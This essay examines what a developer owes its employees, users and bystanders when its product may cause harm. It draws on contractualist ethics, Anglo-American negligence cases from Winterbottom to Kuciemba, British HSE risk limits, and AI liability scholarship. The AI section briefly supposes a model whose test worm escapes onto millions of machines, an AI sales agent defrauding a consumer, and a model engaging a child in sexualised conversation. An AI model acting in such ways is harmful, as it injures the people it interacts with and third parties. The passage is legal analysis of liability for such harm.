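# Who a developer owes protection to when its own product may cause harm

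## The people a risky product can harm, and what each can claim

A dangerous product can injure the people who make it, the people who use it and people who have never heard of it. Its developer, the firm that makes it and decides whether and how to release it, is often the first to know of the danger. Product law, safety regulation and moral philosophy all deal with what the developer then owes, and to whom. This is hard to settle when a firm expects its product to cause serious harm and cannot protect everyone equally. Chemical companies and vaccine makers have had to decide whom to protect, and now AI laboratories have too. The question arises, for example, in a reported remark about a bunker for OpenAI's scientists.

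Employees, managers and directors are the firm's insiders. Their households sometimes count as insiders too, since a worker can carry a hazard home on clothing. Users are people who use the product, whether or not they paid for it. Bystanders are people the product harms even though they did not make, buy or use it. Users and bystanders together make up the public.

These groups differ in ways that affect what they can claim. Insiders often face the most concentrated exposure, while bystanders may each face very little but number in the millions. Employees agreed to a job and are paid for it, and users chose the product and get some benefit from it, but neither group agreed to a danger that the firm kept secret. A worker's spouse shares the wage without having agreed to anything. Bystanders didn't agree to anything either, and they may not benefit at all. Shrader-Frechette (1998), in *Risk*,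 draws a similar line between societal risks, such as those from a liquefied natural gas plant, which people mostly bear involuntarily, and individual risks, such as a fatty diet, which they more often choose. People also differ in how easily they can avoid the danger. An employee may know about it and still be unable to afford to leave, whereas a user can often just stop using the product. Bystanders who don't know about the danger can't act to avoid it.

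In *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, Hansson (2018) sorts people by whether they are exposed to a risk, benefit from it, or decide about it. One person can have several of these roles, and the analyst looks for troubling combinations. A developer's directors decide about the risk and benefit from it, while a bystander may only be exposed to it. This matters for insider priority, the practice of giving insiders protection, warning or supplies before users or the public. Directors who protect themselves first are no longer exposed but still decide and benefit, which is a reason for unease even if their protection takes nothing from anyone else.

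### Harming, failing to rescue, and special ties

A firm harms its neighbours if its gas escapes and kills them, but it fails to rescue them if the gas is somebody else's and it keeps its spare masks in a cupboard. Many philosophers hold that harming is harder to justify than failing to rescue, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* reviews the dispute. James Rachels attacked the distinction with a pair of cases. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath, while Jones, who had planned to do the same, finds the boy already drowning and watches. Jones seems no better than Smith. Warren Quinn replied that the distinction concerns how much justification is needed, which is more for overriding a person's right against harm than for overriding a person's claim to aid. On his view, an unjustified killing and an unjustified failure to save can still be equally bad.

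A developer that has already sold the dangerous product fits neither description neatly. The closest case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry involves a woman who has poisoned a teapot from which one man drinks every afternoon. She can warn him or save five strangers from drowning, but not both. Ordinarily a rescuer should save five over one, but here the intuition is that she must warn the man, because otherwise her earlier act will have killed him. Yet she may not drive over an unconscious person to reach the teapot, even if that is the only way and five people are about to drink from it. The duty to remove a danger one has created therefore seems stronger than the duty to rescue and weaker than the duty not to kill.

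This means a developer should put the people its product endangers ahead of people in other kinds of trouble, though it does not rank employees against neighbours when the same product threatens both. It also makes it hard for the developer to treat a recall or a public warning as generosity.

Loyalty to staff rests instead on special obligations, which are owed to particular people because of a promise, relationship or role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* contrasts these with natural duties, which are owed to everyone. Warning a stranger at a bar that someone has poisoned her drink is a natural duty, because anyone who knew would have to do it. Reminding a friend that he gave up alcohol for Lent is a special obligation if one has promised to. On this account, a firm has a duty to warn bystanders of a lethal danger even if it has no contract with them.

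A firm's special obligations to its employees are comparatively easy to justify. Even voluntarists, who hold that such duties arise only from an agent's own voluntary acts, accept that contracts create them. Special obligations to neighbouring households are harder to justify, because the firm has usually promised them nothing. Another school reduces special obligations to general ones, such as a duty to protect those who are vulnerable to one's conduct. On this view, an employee has a stronger claim than a neighbour only to the extent that the employee is more vulnerable.

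Even a genuine special obligation has limits. McNaughton and Rawling (2011), in *Deontological ethics*, point out that duties of relationship are owed only to people in the relationship, whereas the constraint against unjust killing protects everyone. A firm's contracts with its staff therefore do not permit it to endanger a town. Outsiders can also raise what Samuel Scheffler calls the distributive objection, which asks why some people should get more merely because of their relationship to the giver. A common reply is that the giver owes insiders more without owing outsiders any less. This reply works well enough for pensions, but badly for the last respirator, because giving it to an employee means that a neighbour goes without.

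Three questions are easy to confuse: how much risk the firm may impose on each group, whom it must warn, and who comes first when protection is scarce. A firm might be entitled to impose a small risk and still owe people a warning about it. Warning the staff, unlike giving them respirators, leaves no less for the neighbours, so a firm that warns its staff first needs a reason other than scarcity for making the neighbours wait. A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to injure a given class of people. The courts' tests for when a firm owes one need not match the moral answers.

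### One product, three groups

Suppose a developer expects its product to expose three groups to the following risks of death. The last column assumes that each person's death is independent of everyone else's.

| Group | People | Risk to each person | Expected deaths | Chance of at least one death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 63% |
| Users | 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | over 99.99% |
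| Bystanders | 50,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 50 | almost 100% |

The expected deaths in each group are the number of people in it multiplied by the risk to each person. An employee faces a hundred times a user's risk and a thousand times a bystander's. Yet employees account for only one of the 61 expected deaths and bystanders for 50, because there are far more bystanders.

Suppose the firm can afford only one safety measure, which would remove all the danger to one group. If it wants to minimise deaths, it protects the bystanders, and 11 expected deaths remain. If it wants to help the worst-placed individual, it protects the employees, and 60 remain. Loyalty to staff leads to the same choice only because employees happen to face the highest individual risk. If each employee's risk were 1 in 10 million, the worst-placed individuals would be the users, but a loyal firm would still use its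 one measure to protect staff, preventing 0.0001 expected deaths.

The result changes if the firm protects people one at a time. With 1,000 doses of a perfect antidote, it prevents one expected death by treating its employees, 0.01 by treating users and 0.001 by treating bystanders. In this case, a firm that counts deaths impartially also treats its employees first. A good deal of the argument over insider priority therefore depends on whether the firm is giving doses to individuals or choosing a change, such as a safer design, that would cover millions of people at once.

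Minimising expected deaths can also put an insider at high risk. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, describes a gas leak in a chemical factory. The only competent repairman can fix it at a 0.9 risk of dying, or the factory can vent the gas and expose each of 10,000 neighbours to a 0.001 risk. Expected deaths are 0.9 if he goes in and 10 if the gas is vented, so a firm that minimises them sends him in. Hansson argues that a rational decision-maker may refuse to, out of fairness to him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) has a version in which the totals are closer, with a 0.9 risk to one person against 0.01 to each of a hundred, so refusing adds only 0.1 expected deaths. Refusal is much easier to defend there than at the factory, where it adds about nine expected deaths among neighbours who, unlike the repairman, never took a job working with gas.

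### Prospects beforehand and outcomes afterwards

The best-known theory on which such numbers do not settle the matter is the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's form of contractualism, which holds that an act is wrong if it violates principles that nobody could reasonably reject. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer 2025) describes two main constraints on reasonable rejection. People may object only on their own behalf, so small complaints never add up to a large one. And nobody may reasonably reject a principle when every alternative would burden someone else much more. Killing one man to spare others slight discomfort is therefore wrong, however many millions of people would be spared.

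This is clear enough when the outcomes are certain, but contractualists disagree about when to measure a complaint if there is only a risk of harm. Those who take the ex ante view consider each person's prospects beforehand and discount a possible harm by how unlikely it is. Those who take the ex post view consider the outcome they expect afterwards and give the victim's harm its full weight, even though nobody yet knows who the victim will be.

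*On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) examines a case from Johann Frick that shows the difference between the ex ante and ex post views. A virus will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. Vaccine 1 saves them all but paralyses one leg of each child. Vaccine 2 gives every child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death. If death is worth 0, full health 10 and life with a paralysed leg 8, then Vaccine 1 is worth 8 to each child and Vaccine 2 is worth 0.999 × 10, or 9.99. Frick chooses Vaccine 2 because it is in every child's interest beforehand, and one can say so to each of them, including those who go on to die. On the ex post view, Vaccine 1 is better, because some child will almost certainly die under Vaccine 2 and death is a worse burden than a paralysed leg.

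Critics of the ex ante view object that it gives too much moral weight to ignorance about who will be harmed. Suikkanen (2019), in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, retells a case by Sophia Reibetanz Moreau in which a hundred labourers are about to till a field that hides one mine, which one of them is certain to hit. The only person who can clear it would catch pneumonia doing so, a harm a tenth as bad as the blast. Beforehand, each labourer has a 1% chance of a harm ten times as bad as pneumonia, so each one's complaint is only a tenth as strong as the mine-clearer's. On the ex ante view, the mine-clearer may therefore leave the mine in place. That seems wrong when someone is certain to be seriously injured, even if no one knows who.

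Rüger makes a similar point with another vaccine, which is certain to fail a thousand children because of their genes. If the doctors know which children these are, Frick rules the vaccine out. If a computer fault destroys the test results, each child's prospects look as good as under Vaccine 2, so Frick has to allow it, although just as many children will die. A developer could likewise keep everyone's complaint small by never finding out who is susceptible. Frick's partial answer is that a firm may rely on its ignorance only if finding out would cost more than it can justifiably be expected to spend. The firm therefore could not skip a cheap test, but this answer does not help when the information cannot be recovered.

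The ex post view also has a problem, because it forbids too much. Endörfer considers ten million people who live under flight paths and never fly, each with a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of injury from falling debris. We should expect ten injuries, and each one outweighs any single passenger's loss from not flying. Air travel would therefore have to stop, as would many other large-scale activities.

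Scanlon first judged complaints by outcomes, partly because judging by prospects seemed to permit repugnant schemes such as forced medical experiments on a few people chosen at random. By 2013 he had come to favor prospects. Suikkanen proposes a compromise that would count both the harms people suffer and the risks they live under. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* defends another, which discounts complaints for objective chance but not for mere ignorance. Children whose genes already determine that they will be harmed would then presumably have a complaint at full strength.

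In the example of the three groups, an employee has by far the strongest complaint if complaints are judged before any harm occurs (the ex ante view). That is no longer true if they are judged afterwards, because a dead bystander has lost as much as a dead employee. Giving insiders priority because they run the greatest personal risk therefore relies on the ex ante view.

Bystanders are a problem for that view too. Frick's argument works because the child who runs the risk also gets the vaccine. If a bystander gains nothing from a product, the developer cannot tell her that its release was in her best interest. On the ex ante view, the firm may still go ahead if her burden, discounted by its probability, is smaller than what some user would lose without the product. But that weighs her interests against someone else's, and even before any harm occurs, the release leaves her with a risk and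 no benefit.

Hansson starts from a presumptive right not to be exposed to risk by others. The right cannot be absolute, or nobody could drive through a town. If the total benefit could override it, one person could be made to bear a risk purely for another's gain. Requiring each risk to bring a net benefit to each person would also rule out driving. Hansson therefore looks at whole systems of exchange, in which a woman may live near a factory whose product she never buys, while strangers live near the one that supplies her. Mutual advantage is not enough, because a society could load its dangerous work onto a lower class that ends up only marginally better off than it would be outside society. The final criterion allows exposure only within an equitable system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. A token rise in pay for hazardous work could fail that test, as could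 a plant that exposes its neighbours to fumes and brings them little benefit. Hansson calls the criterion preliminary, and it does not specify how much risk is too much.

The two views also differ on compensation, which is one way to make such a system fairer. Rahul Kumar, who judges by prospects, would permit air travel if airlines take due care and anyone who is hurt can claim compensation. Endörfer doubts that judging by prospects can justify that right to compensation. Suppose Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies, loses an arm to falling debris. Before the accident, his complaint was a one-in-a-million chance of that injury, so reasoning from prospects seems to justify only a payment discounted by those odds. If full compensation for the injury is a million dollars, Jeb would get one dollar. Endörfer thinks he should get the million. A claim of that size is worth something to Jeb only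 if whoever owes it can pay.

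## How product law came to protect bystanders and workers' families

Jeb could sue the airline for negligence. To win, he would have to show that the airline had a duty to take care not to injure people like him, that it breached that duty by taking less care than a reasonable airline would have, and that the breach caused an injury for which the law gives compensation.

A jury usually decides whether a firm was careless and whether its carelessness caused the injury, but a judge decides whether the firm had a duty at all. The California Supreme Court's *Kesner v. Superior Court* (2016) explains that judges decide duty for whole categories of cases. Its example is a motorist who left the freeway and hit a parked tractor-trailer. Whether the trucker had parked 6, 16 or 26 feet from the traffic was relevant to how careful he had been, but not to whether truckers who park beside a freeway owe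 other motorists any care. A ruling of no duty ends every claim in its category, including the claims of people whom a careless firm injured.

Negligence law combines the two ways of judging complaints about risk, because it bases the duty on what a reasonable firm could have foreseen and the damages on what happened. If the airline was careless, Jeb can claim for the whole injury, no matter how unlikely it was. If the airline took reasonable care, he gets nothing unless some form of strict liability applies, which makes a firm pay for harm however careful it was.

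### From buyers to bystanders

Courts once rejected almost all claims against a firm from people who had not dealt with it directly. In August 1840 a mail coach broke down and lamed its driver, Winterbottom, for life. A contractor named Wright had promised the Postmaster-General to supply the coach and keep it safe, while another firm supplied the horses and hired the driver. Winterbottom sued Wright over hidden defects in the coach. In *Winterbottom v. Wright* (1842), the English Court of Exchequer held that he had no claim, even if everything he alleged was true, because he was not a party to Wright's contract. Lawyers call the relationship between the parties to a contract "privity of contract".

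The judges mainly feared that too many people would be able to sue. Wright's lawyer had warned them that everyone hurt in a recent railway accident near Versailles might sue the maker of the defective axle. Baron Alderson thought that if the court went one step beyond the contracting parties, there was "no reason why we should not go fifty". Lord Abinger added that a supplier who had satisfied his customer and settled his accounts should not have to reopen them for a stranger. Alderson also remarked that the driver could have avoided the hardship by making himself a party to the contract, though the Post Office seems unlikely to have agreed to that. Wright's lawyer cited a recent case as authority that a coachman could not sue his own employer for such an accident either. Lord Abinger accepted that the driver might have no remedy against anyone.

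The same limit applied in New York until the state's Court of Appeals decided *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co* in 1916. *One Step Forward Two Steps Back* (2026), a history of how the state's courts reached that decision, calls the change startling. Donald MacPherson was thrown from his Buick when a wooden wheel crumbled. Buick had bought the wheel from another manufacturer and had not inspected it, although a reasonable inspection could have revealed the bad wood. Buick argued that it owed care only to the dealer, who had bought the car from Buick and resold it to MacPherson. Judge Benjamin Cardozo replied that the dealer was the one person who would almost certainly not be using the car.

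Under Cardozo's test, a maker owes care to people other than the buyer if its product is reasonably certain to endanger life and limb when negligently made, and if the maker knows those people will use it without testing it again. The maker owes this duty whatever its contracts say. The danger must be probable and not merely possible, but the test concerns how likely an injury is if the product is badly made. Buick had received 80,000 wheels from the same supplier, and no earlier one had turned out to be made of bad wood, but a car that can do fifty miles an hour on a rotten wheel is very likely to hurt somebody. A firm therefore cannot escape the duty by pointing out that its defects are rare.

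British law followed in 1932. May Donoghue said that she fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle with a decomposed snail in it. A friend had bought the drink, so she had no contract with anybody. In *M'Alister or Donoghue (Pauper) v Stevenson*, the House of Lords held by three to two that a manufacturer owes care to the final consumer when nobody is likely to inspect the goods on the way. One dissenting speech treated the coachman's case as "closely applicable", but Lord Atkin, in the majority, thought that the coachman had relied on Wright's promise to the Postmaster-General, and that this promise created no direct relation between Wright and the coachman. Atkin also stated a broader principle, that people must take reasonable care not to injure their neighbours, meaning anyone so closely affected by an act that the person doing it ought to have them in mind. A neighbour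 in this sense need not have bought or used anything.

Foreseeability can also exclude people. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), railway guards helped a man onto a moving train and dislodged his package, which held fireworks. The explosion knocked over scales some distance away, injuring Helen Palsgraf, who was waiting on the platform. Cardozo, writing for a majority of four to three, held that the guards might have been careless towards the man, but that nothing about the package suggested any danger to a woman standing so far away. The railway had therefore breached no duty to her. Judge William Andrews, dissenting, thought that everyone owes care to the world at large and that courts should limit liability by how closely the careless act and the injury are connected. Palsgraf had bought a ticket, but under the majority's test her claim depended on whether harm to her was foreseeable,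 not on whether she was a customer.

Palsgraf's case does little to help a developer that expects its product to do serious harm. The railway won because it had no reason to foresee harm to her, whereas a firm that predicts deaths among its neighbours in its own documents has already foreseen harm to them. The firm can still argue that an injury was of a quite different kind from those it predicted, or that the victim belonged to a group it had no reason to consider.

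These cases concerned carelessness, but by the 1960s California also held manufacturers strictly liable for injuries from defective products. In *Elmore v. American Motors Corp* (1969), the California Supreme Court decided whether bystanders could rely on that rule. Sandra Elmore's Rambler station wagon had done 2,751 miles when another driver saw sparks underneath it. The Rambler swerved across the road and hit Anna May Waters's car. An engineer testified that the drive shaft had come loose before the collision. Both women sued the manufacturer and the dealer, although Waters had neither bought nor used the Rambler.

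The court allowed both claims. It also suggested that if the law treated the two women differently, it should favour Waters, because a bystander, unlike a buyer, usually cannot inspect the product or choose a reputable maker and shop.

This argument is weaker on inspection than on choice. Strict liability was meant for goods that people use without inspecting them, and Elmore could hardly have found a faulty drive shaft. She had noticed the car shimmying at speed, but her husband drove it and thought it wasn't serious. She could, however, have bought a different car, paid more for a safer one or done without, whereas Waters could have avoided the risk only by staying off the road. So the court was probably right that bystanders have the better claim to protection, but its rule gives them only the same protection as buyers. A bystander must still show a defect, which may be difficult if the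 product is dangerous even when it works as its maker intended.

### Why employees usually cannot sue

Employees who sue their own employer are in a different position, because American states have workers' compensation schemes that pay for injuries at work whether or not the employer was careless. The California Supreme Court's *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks, Inc.* (2023) describes California's scheme as a bargain in which the employer accepts liability without fault but pays limited sums, and the employee gets fairly quick and certain payment but gives up the wider damages that a jury could award. With limited exceptions, the employee has no other remedy against the employer.

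Suppose a leak from a factory causes the same injury to a worker and a passer-by. The compensation scheme pays the worker $300,000. A jury would award the passer-by $1.5 million if it found the firm negligent. Leaving aside legal costs and delay, her claim is worth more than the worker's if her chance of winning is above 20%. But if the firm took proper care, she gets nothing in negligence, while the worker still gets $300,000. Who fares better therefore depends on how careless the firm was and how easily the passer-by can prove it.

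The bar on suing covers only the employer, so a painter who falls from a badly built scaffold can still sue the outside contractor who built it. The developer's own staff can't do the same, because their employer made the product that injured them. An office worker injured by the product at another company may be able to sue the developer for full damages, while an engineer at the developer with the same injury could not.

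Some relatives lose their claims too. A woman can't sue her husband's employer over his death at work, or over the companionship she loses when he is injured there, because either claim requires her to prove his injury. Relatives who suffer a separate injury can sue. In an earlier California case, a pregnant woman inhaled toxic fumes at work and her daughter was born with permanent neurological damage. The daughter's claim could go ahead because it was for her own injury and didn't require proof that her mother had been injured.

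### Asbestos and COVID carried home

Even if a relative's claim escapes the compensation bar, the employer may not have owed the relative a duty of care. California's highest court has twice considered whether employers owe this duty for hazards that workers carried home, and it reached opposite answers.

*Kesner* combined two claims over asbestos exposure in the 1970s. Johnny Kesner spent about three nights a week at the home of an uncle who worked in a brake-shoe plant and sometimes roughhoused with him while still in his work clothes. Lynne Haver lived with a railway worker who, according to her children, brought asbestos fibres home on his body and clothing. Both died of mesothelioma, a cancer closely associated with asbestos.

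Under California law, everyone owes reasonable care to people their conduct may injure, and judges make exceptions only for clear reasons of policy. They consider how foreseeable the harm was, how closely it was connected to the firm's conduct, how blameworthy that conduct was and how much of a burden a duty would impose. The danger of asbestos to workers' families was foreseeable by the 1970s. In 1965, a medical journal reported deaths from mesothelioma among people whose only exposure was living with an asbestos worker. Federal rules of 1972 required employers to provide special clothing, changing rooms and separate lockers, and to send contaminated laundry out in sealed, labelled containers. These precautions were no more burdensome than protecting the workers themselves.

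The companies' best argument was that they would have no way to distinguish a wife from a babysitter, a carpool partner or a fellow bus passenger. The court responded by limiting the duty to people who live with the worker, who generally have close contact with him over a long time. They need not be relatives, because the harm comes from breathing the fibres. A nephew who sleeps over three nights a week is a borderline case. The limit excludes some people with good claims, and the court acknowledged that a regular carpool companion might be one of them.

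It is not settled how far other states agree. *California's Latest Litigation Invitation* (Cutting, 2017) reports that most courts to consider such a duty had declined to recognise it. That count may well be correct, but the California judges thought the companies had misread the cases behind such counts. Some concerned earlier decades, when the danger was harder to foresee. Others were claims against makers of asbestos products, who could not control where the fibres went once they had sold them. Courts in New York and Michigan had required some prior relationship between the firm and the injured person. In a state with that requirement, a worker's wife is still in much the same position as the coachman in 1842.

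*Kuciemba* arose from a building site in San Francisco, where in 2020 Victory Woodworks allegedly transferred workers who may have been exposed to COVID, without taking the precautions that a county health order required. Robert Kuciemba caught the virus and infected his wife, Corby, who spent several weeks in hospital, at one point on a respirator. Robert filed for workers' compensation, and Corby sued for negligence, which the compensation scheme did not bar. The judges agreed that her infection was foreseeable and that the company's conduct would be blameworthy. They also rejected the company's argument that it could owe her a duty only if it had a special relationship with her. That requirement applies when a firm fails to protect someone from a third person's violence, but here the firm had allegedly created the risk itself. But they still held that employers have no duty to prevent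 the spread of COVID to their employees' households.

The court's main reason for rejecting a duty in 2023 was scale. Relatively few companies used asbestos and mesothelioma is rare, whereas a duty covering COVID would have made every employer in California a possible defendant and given millions of people a possible claim. This reasoning does not fit well with *Kesner*, where the same court refused to count the cost of compensating victims as a reason against a duty and said that the most relevant burden was the cost of taking care. In 2023 the court replied that its list of policy factors also includes the consequences of liability. But if the number of possible victims counts against a duty, a developer whose product could injure millions would have a better defence than one whose product could injure a few hundred.

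The difficulty of tracing the harm is a better reason. The workplace was the only plausible source of the asbestos, but Robert could have caught COVID in a shop or on the way to work. Corby's lawyers replied that this was an argument about causation, and that the court had to accept her allegations as true at that stage. But infections occurred even where firms did everything right. If disputes about causation had to wait until later in each case, those firms would have faced lawsuits that they could not get dismissed early.

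The judges also worried that liability would lead essential businesses to slow down or close. This is plausible for the first months of a pandemic, although the county's order already required the precautions. A duty limited to firms that broke such an order would have exposed careful firms to less liability. But the parties would still have disputed where each person caught the virus, and the judges were deciding for the whole category of cases. They took no view on whether the order itself could create a duty to households.

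The court's objection to a household limit is the weakest part of the ruling. Because COVID can spread in fifteen minutes, limiting the duty to households would leave out a larger share of the injured than it did with asbestos, but imposing no duty leaves out all of them. The objection gives the firm little support unless the larger group would also be unmanageable, and in that case the reasons for denying a duty are the number of possible claims and the difficulty of tracing infections.

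Corby Kuciemba was therefore worse off than her husband, Robert, or Lynne Haver's family. Robert could claim compensation without proving fault, and Haver's children could try to prove negligence, but Corby could do neither. The two rulings support protecting households when a hazard plainly comes from one workplace and the firm can contain it at modest cost. The argument for refusing them protection just because the hazard spreads easily is much weaker.

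### What AI developers owe, and to whom

AI developers face the same questions about foreseeability and scale. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that a firm owes reasonable care to everyone whose person or property its activities foreseeably put at risk, whether or not they have a contract with it. In one example, a company asks its model to write a computer worm as a test, and the worm escapes and damages millions of machines. The machines' owners could sue the company for failing to contain the test, even if they had never used its products.

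In another example, a company releases a model without reasonable safeguards and a criminal uses it to write the worm. The owners' case is harder here, because some courts refuse to hold a manufacturer liable for what a criminal does with its product. The authors think that public warnings from AI experts, and the companies' own acknowledgement of the danger, will help show that the misuse was foreseeable. But they note that judges sometimes limit liability because it would otherwise be "enormous" or "indeterminate", much as the court did in Corby Kuciemba's case.

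Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, develops the argument further in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Negligence is the only kind of injury liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law. Many scholars would prefer strict liability, under either product law or the rules for abnormally dangerous activities such as storing explosives. Ramakrishnan defends negligence because it covers more of what AI developers do and can take account of benefits to people who never pay for the product. Under strict liability, a firm that had to pay for all the harm its model caused, but couldn't charge for all the benefits, might hold back useful capabilities.

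State courts have not clearly decided whether software is a product or a service. Even if they call it a product, Ramakrishnan argues, product liability will not cover harm that occurs without a commercial sale. A firm may use a dangerous model only internally, or thieves may steal it, and many developers give models away. In the case of the escaped worm, if the company never sold or distributed the model, the bystanders harmed would have to rely on negligence law.

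The other problem is that, although *Elmore* lets a bystander sue over a defective product, one common test of whether a product is defective is based on what consumers legitimately expect of it. Ramakrishnan worries that this focus could lead jurors to give too little weight to everyone else's interests, and to concentrate on the finished product at the expense of the procedures by which the firm developed it. A model that writes a working worm whenever a customer asks for one may do just what the customer expected, so a test based on customers' expectations is a poor guide to what the worm's victims deserve. Negligence instead depends on whether the firm took reasonable care towards the victims.

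Negligence law also has gaps, because it covers purely financial or emotional injury only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan imagines an AI sales agent that defrauds a consumer because its developer was careless, and a model that foreseeably engages a child in sexualised conversations and causes severe distress. The developer may owe neither victim a duty under existing doctrine.

Courts have had reasons for such limits. California does not let investors sue a company's auditors for negligence, partly because a single bad audit could affect vast numbers of investors and because they are often sophisticated enough to protect themselves by contract. Neither reason applies well to the child, who is directly involved with the model and cannot bargain with its developer. The defrauded consumer is easy to identify too, but a developer whose agent served millions of people could face a great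 many such claims.

Ramakrishnan would have courts extend the duty of care so that developers must take reasonable care not to release AI agents whose acts would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person committed them. Ramakrishnan would also let a victim who showed that a model had clearly malfunctioned get to a jury without further evidence of what the developer did wrong. In 1969, the court gave Elmore and Waters some similar help by letting them rely on sparks, a gouge in the road and an engineer's inference to show that the car was defective. Such help matters more to a bystander than to a large customer, who may be able to negotiate access to the developer's records.

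Liability can also discourage a firm from looking for danger, because any written record of what it finds may become evidence for people who later sue it. Contractualists who judge by prospects had a similar problem with firms that prefer not to know who is susceptible. Ramakrishnan considers this a serious defect in relying on lawsuits alone, since the public largely depends on developers to discover these risks. He wants government bodies or independent experts to check that they do.

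### The EU's new product law

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive defines software, including AI, as a product. It is due to apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Any natural person injured by a defective product can claim under it without proving carelessness, whether or not they bought or used the product. Bystanders could already claim under the 1985 directive, so they mainly gain the clear inclusion of software and some help with proof. Courts can order a firm to disclose evidence, and they will presume a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use. This is close to what Ramakrishnan proposes for American negligence law.

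The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to most private property, and the loss of data that people do not use for work. The distressed child could therefore have a claim if a defect caused a recognised psychological condition. A consumer who lost only money could not claim under the directive, and companies cannot claim at all. Free and open-source software falls outside it if nobody develops or supplies it commercially.

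A manufacturer also has a defence if it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. The owners of machines damaged by a worm from an unreleased model would therefore probably have to rely on national negligence law, as they would in the United States.

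## Britain's safety limits, which let workers bear ten times the public's risk

A negligence claim requires an injury, but an employer can break British safety law by putting people at risk, even if nobody is hurt. The *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* gives every employer two general duties. Section 2 requires it to ensure the health, safety and welfare of its employees at work. Section 3 requires it to run its business without exposing anyone else to risks to their health or safety, whether or not they have a contract with the firm.

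Both duties apply "so far as is reasonably practicable", and neither section explicitly allows employees to bear more risk than the neighbours. But the Act treats the two groups differently on information. Under the 1974 text, an employer must give its staff the information and training they need to be safe, and must consult their safety representatives. It has to inform outsiders only in cases the government prescribes.

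The tenfold gap comes from the regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, asked HSE to publish guidelines on how much risk such stations could impose on workers and the public. It did so in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), which it revised in 1992. *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extended the approach to every hazard HSE regulates.

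### Three regions and a cost test

The framework sorts risks into three regions. HSE rules out an activity in the unacceptable region whatever its benefits, unless the firm can make it safer or there are exceptional reasons to keep it. In the tolerable region, the firm may carry on if it keeps the risk as low as reasonably practicable and reviews it periodically. In the broadly acceptable region, HSE does not usually ask the firm to do more, although the legal duty still applies. "Tolerable" means that society will live with a risk for the sake of some benefit, even if not everyone who bears the risk has agreed to it.

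The unacceptable region starts at a risk of death of about 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, who bear such risks for the sake of society as a whole. The broadly acceptable region starts at 1 in a million for both groups, so only the upper limits differ. HSE calls these figures guidelines, and they do not appear in the Act.

HSE based the workers' limit on the risks that British workers already ran. In the 1992 revision, it estimated that the highest risk of death any substantial group ordinarily accepted was around 1 in 1,000 a year. Only fishermen and small groups such as divers and demolition workers faced more. HSE then said, without giving a calculation, that it seemed clear the public's limit should be at least ten times lower. It noted that 1 in 10,000 a year happened to match the average risk of dying in a traffic accident.

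Below the limits, the firm must still keep reducing the risk. Under the test the Court of Appeal set in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), an employer may leave out a precaution only if it can show that the money, time or trouble would be grossly disproportionate to the risk. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to save five employees from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not. A firm can't justify leaving out a precaution by saying that it is short of money.

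There is no formula for when a cost becomes grossly disproportionate, but HSE reports some rules of thumb that its inspectors use. A precaution that protects workers can cost up to three times its benefit. For the public, the limit is twice the benefit when the risk is low and ten times when it is high.

### A plant at both limits

If a plant has 200 workers and 20,000 neighbours, all exposed to the maximum risk allowed, the expected deaths each year are 200 × 1/1,000, or 0.2, among the workers and 20,000 × 1/10,000, or 2, among the neighbours. That is ten neighbours for every worker, even though a worker who stays for forty years has about a 4% chance of dying because of the plant, compared with 0.4% for someone who lives nearby for as long. A limit on each person's risk doesn't limit total deaths. If a product exposed 50 million bystanders to a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, we should expect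 5,000 deaths a year.

The cost test partly makes up for this. In 2001 HSE valued preventing a death at about £1 million, or twice that for cancer. If the plant's deaths are accidental, removing all the danger is worth £200,000 a year for the workers and £2 million for the neighbours. With a multiple of three for workers and ten for neighbours, the firm might have to spend up to £600,000 a year on the workers (£3,000 each) and £20 million on the neighbours (£1,000 each).

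HSE would probably step in long before the plant reached these limits. At a major industrial site, it considers the risk intolerable if the chance of an accident killing 50 or more people is above 1 in 5,000 a year. If the accident would kill exactly 50 neighbours, this allows 0.01 expected deaths a year, or a risk of 1 in 2 million for each of the 20,000 neighbours, which is 200 times stricter than the individual limit. But the rule covers deaths in a single event, so it would not apply to a plant that slowly poisoned two neighbours a year.

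An employer might also try to meet the workers' limit by spreading the danger among more people. If 2,000 workers each did the job for a tenth of the year, each one's risk would fall to 1 in 10,000, but the expected deaths would still be 0.2. HSE guards against this by assessing a hypothetical person with a fixed exposure, so dismissing and replacing workers doesn't lower the assessed risk.

HSE says the individual limits "rarely bite" in practice. In 1999–2000 the death rate was 1 in 12,984 in farming and forestry and 1 in 21,438 in construction. These are averages, though, and a roofer's risk may be much higher than a site manager's.

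### Radiation limits

Radiation law also sets separate limits for workers and the public, measured in millisieverts (mSv), a unit of dose that accounts for the type of radiation and the organs it reaches. In 1992 HSE estimated that each millisievert adds about 5 in 100,000 to a person's risk of fatal cancer. The table uses that figure to convert each yearly dose limit into a risk of death. The American limits are taken from *FINAL CBG Comments on NRC Proposed Rule* (2026), by the Committee to Bridge the Gap, a campaign group.

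| Limits | Workers | Public | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1985 regulations | 50 mSv (1 in 400) | 5 mSv (1 in 4,000) | 10 |
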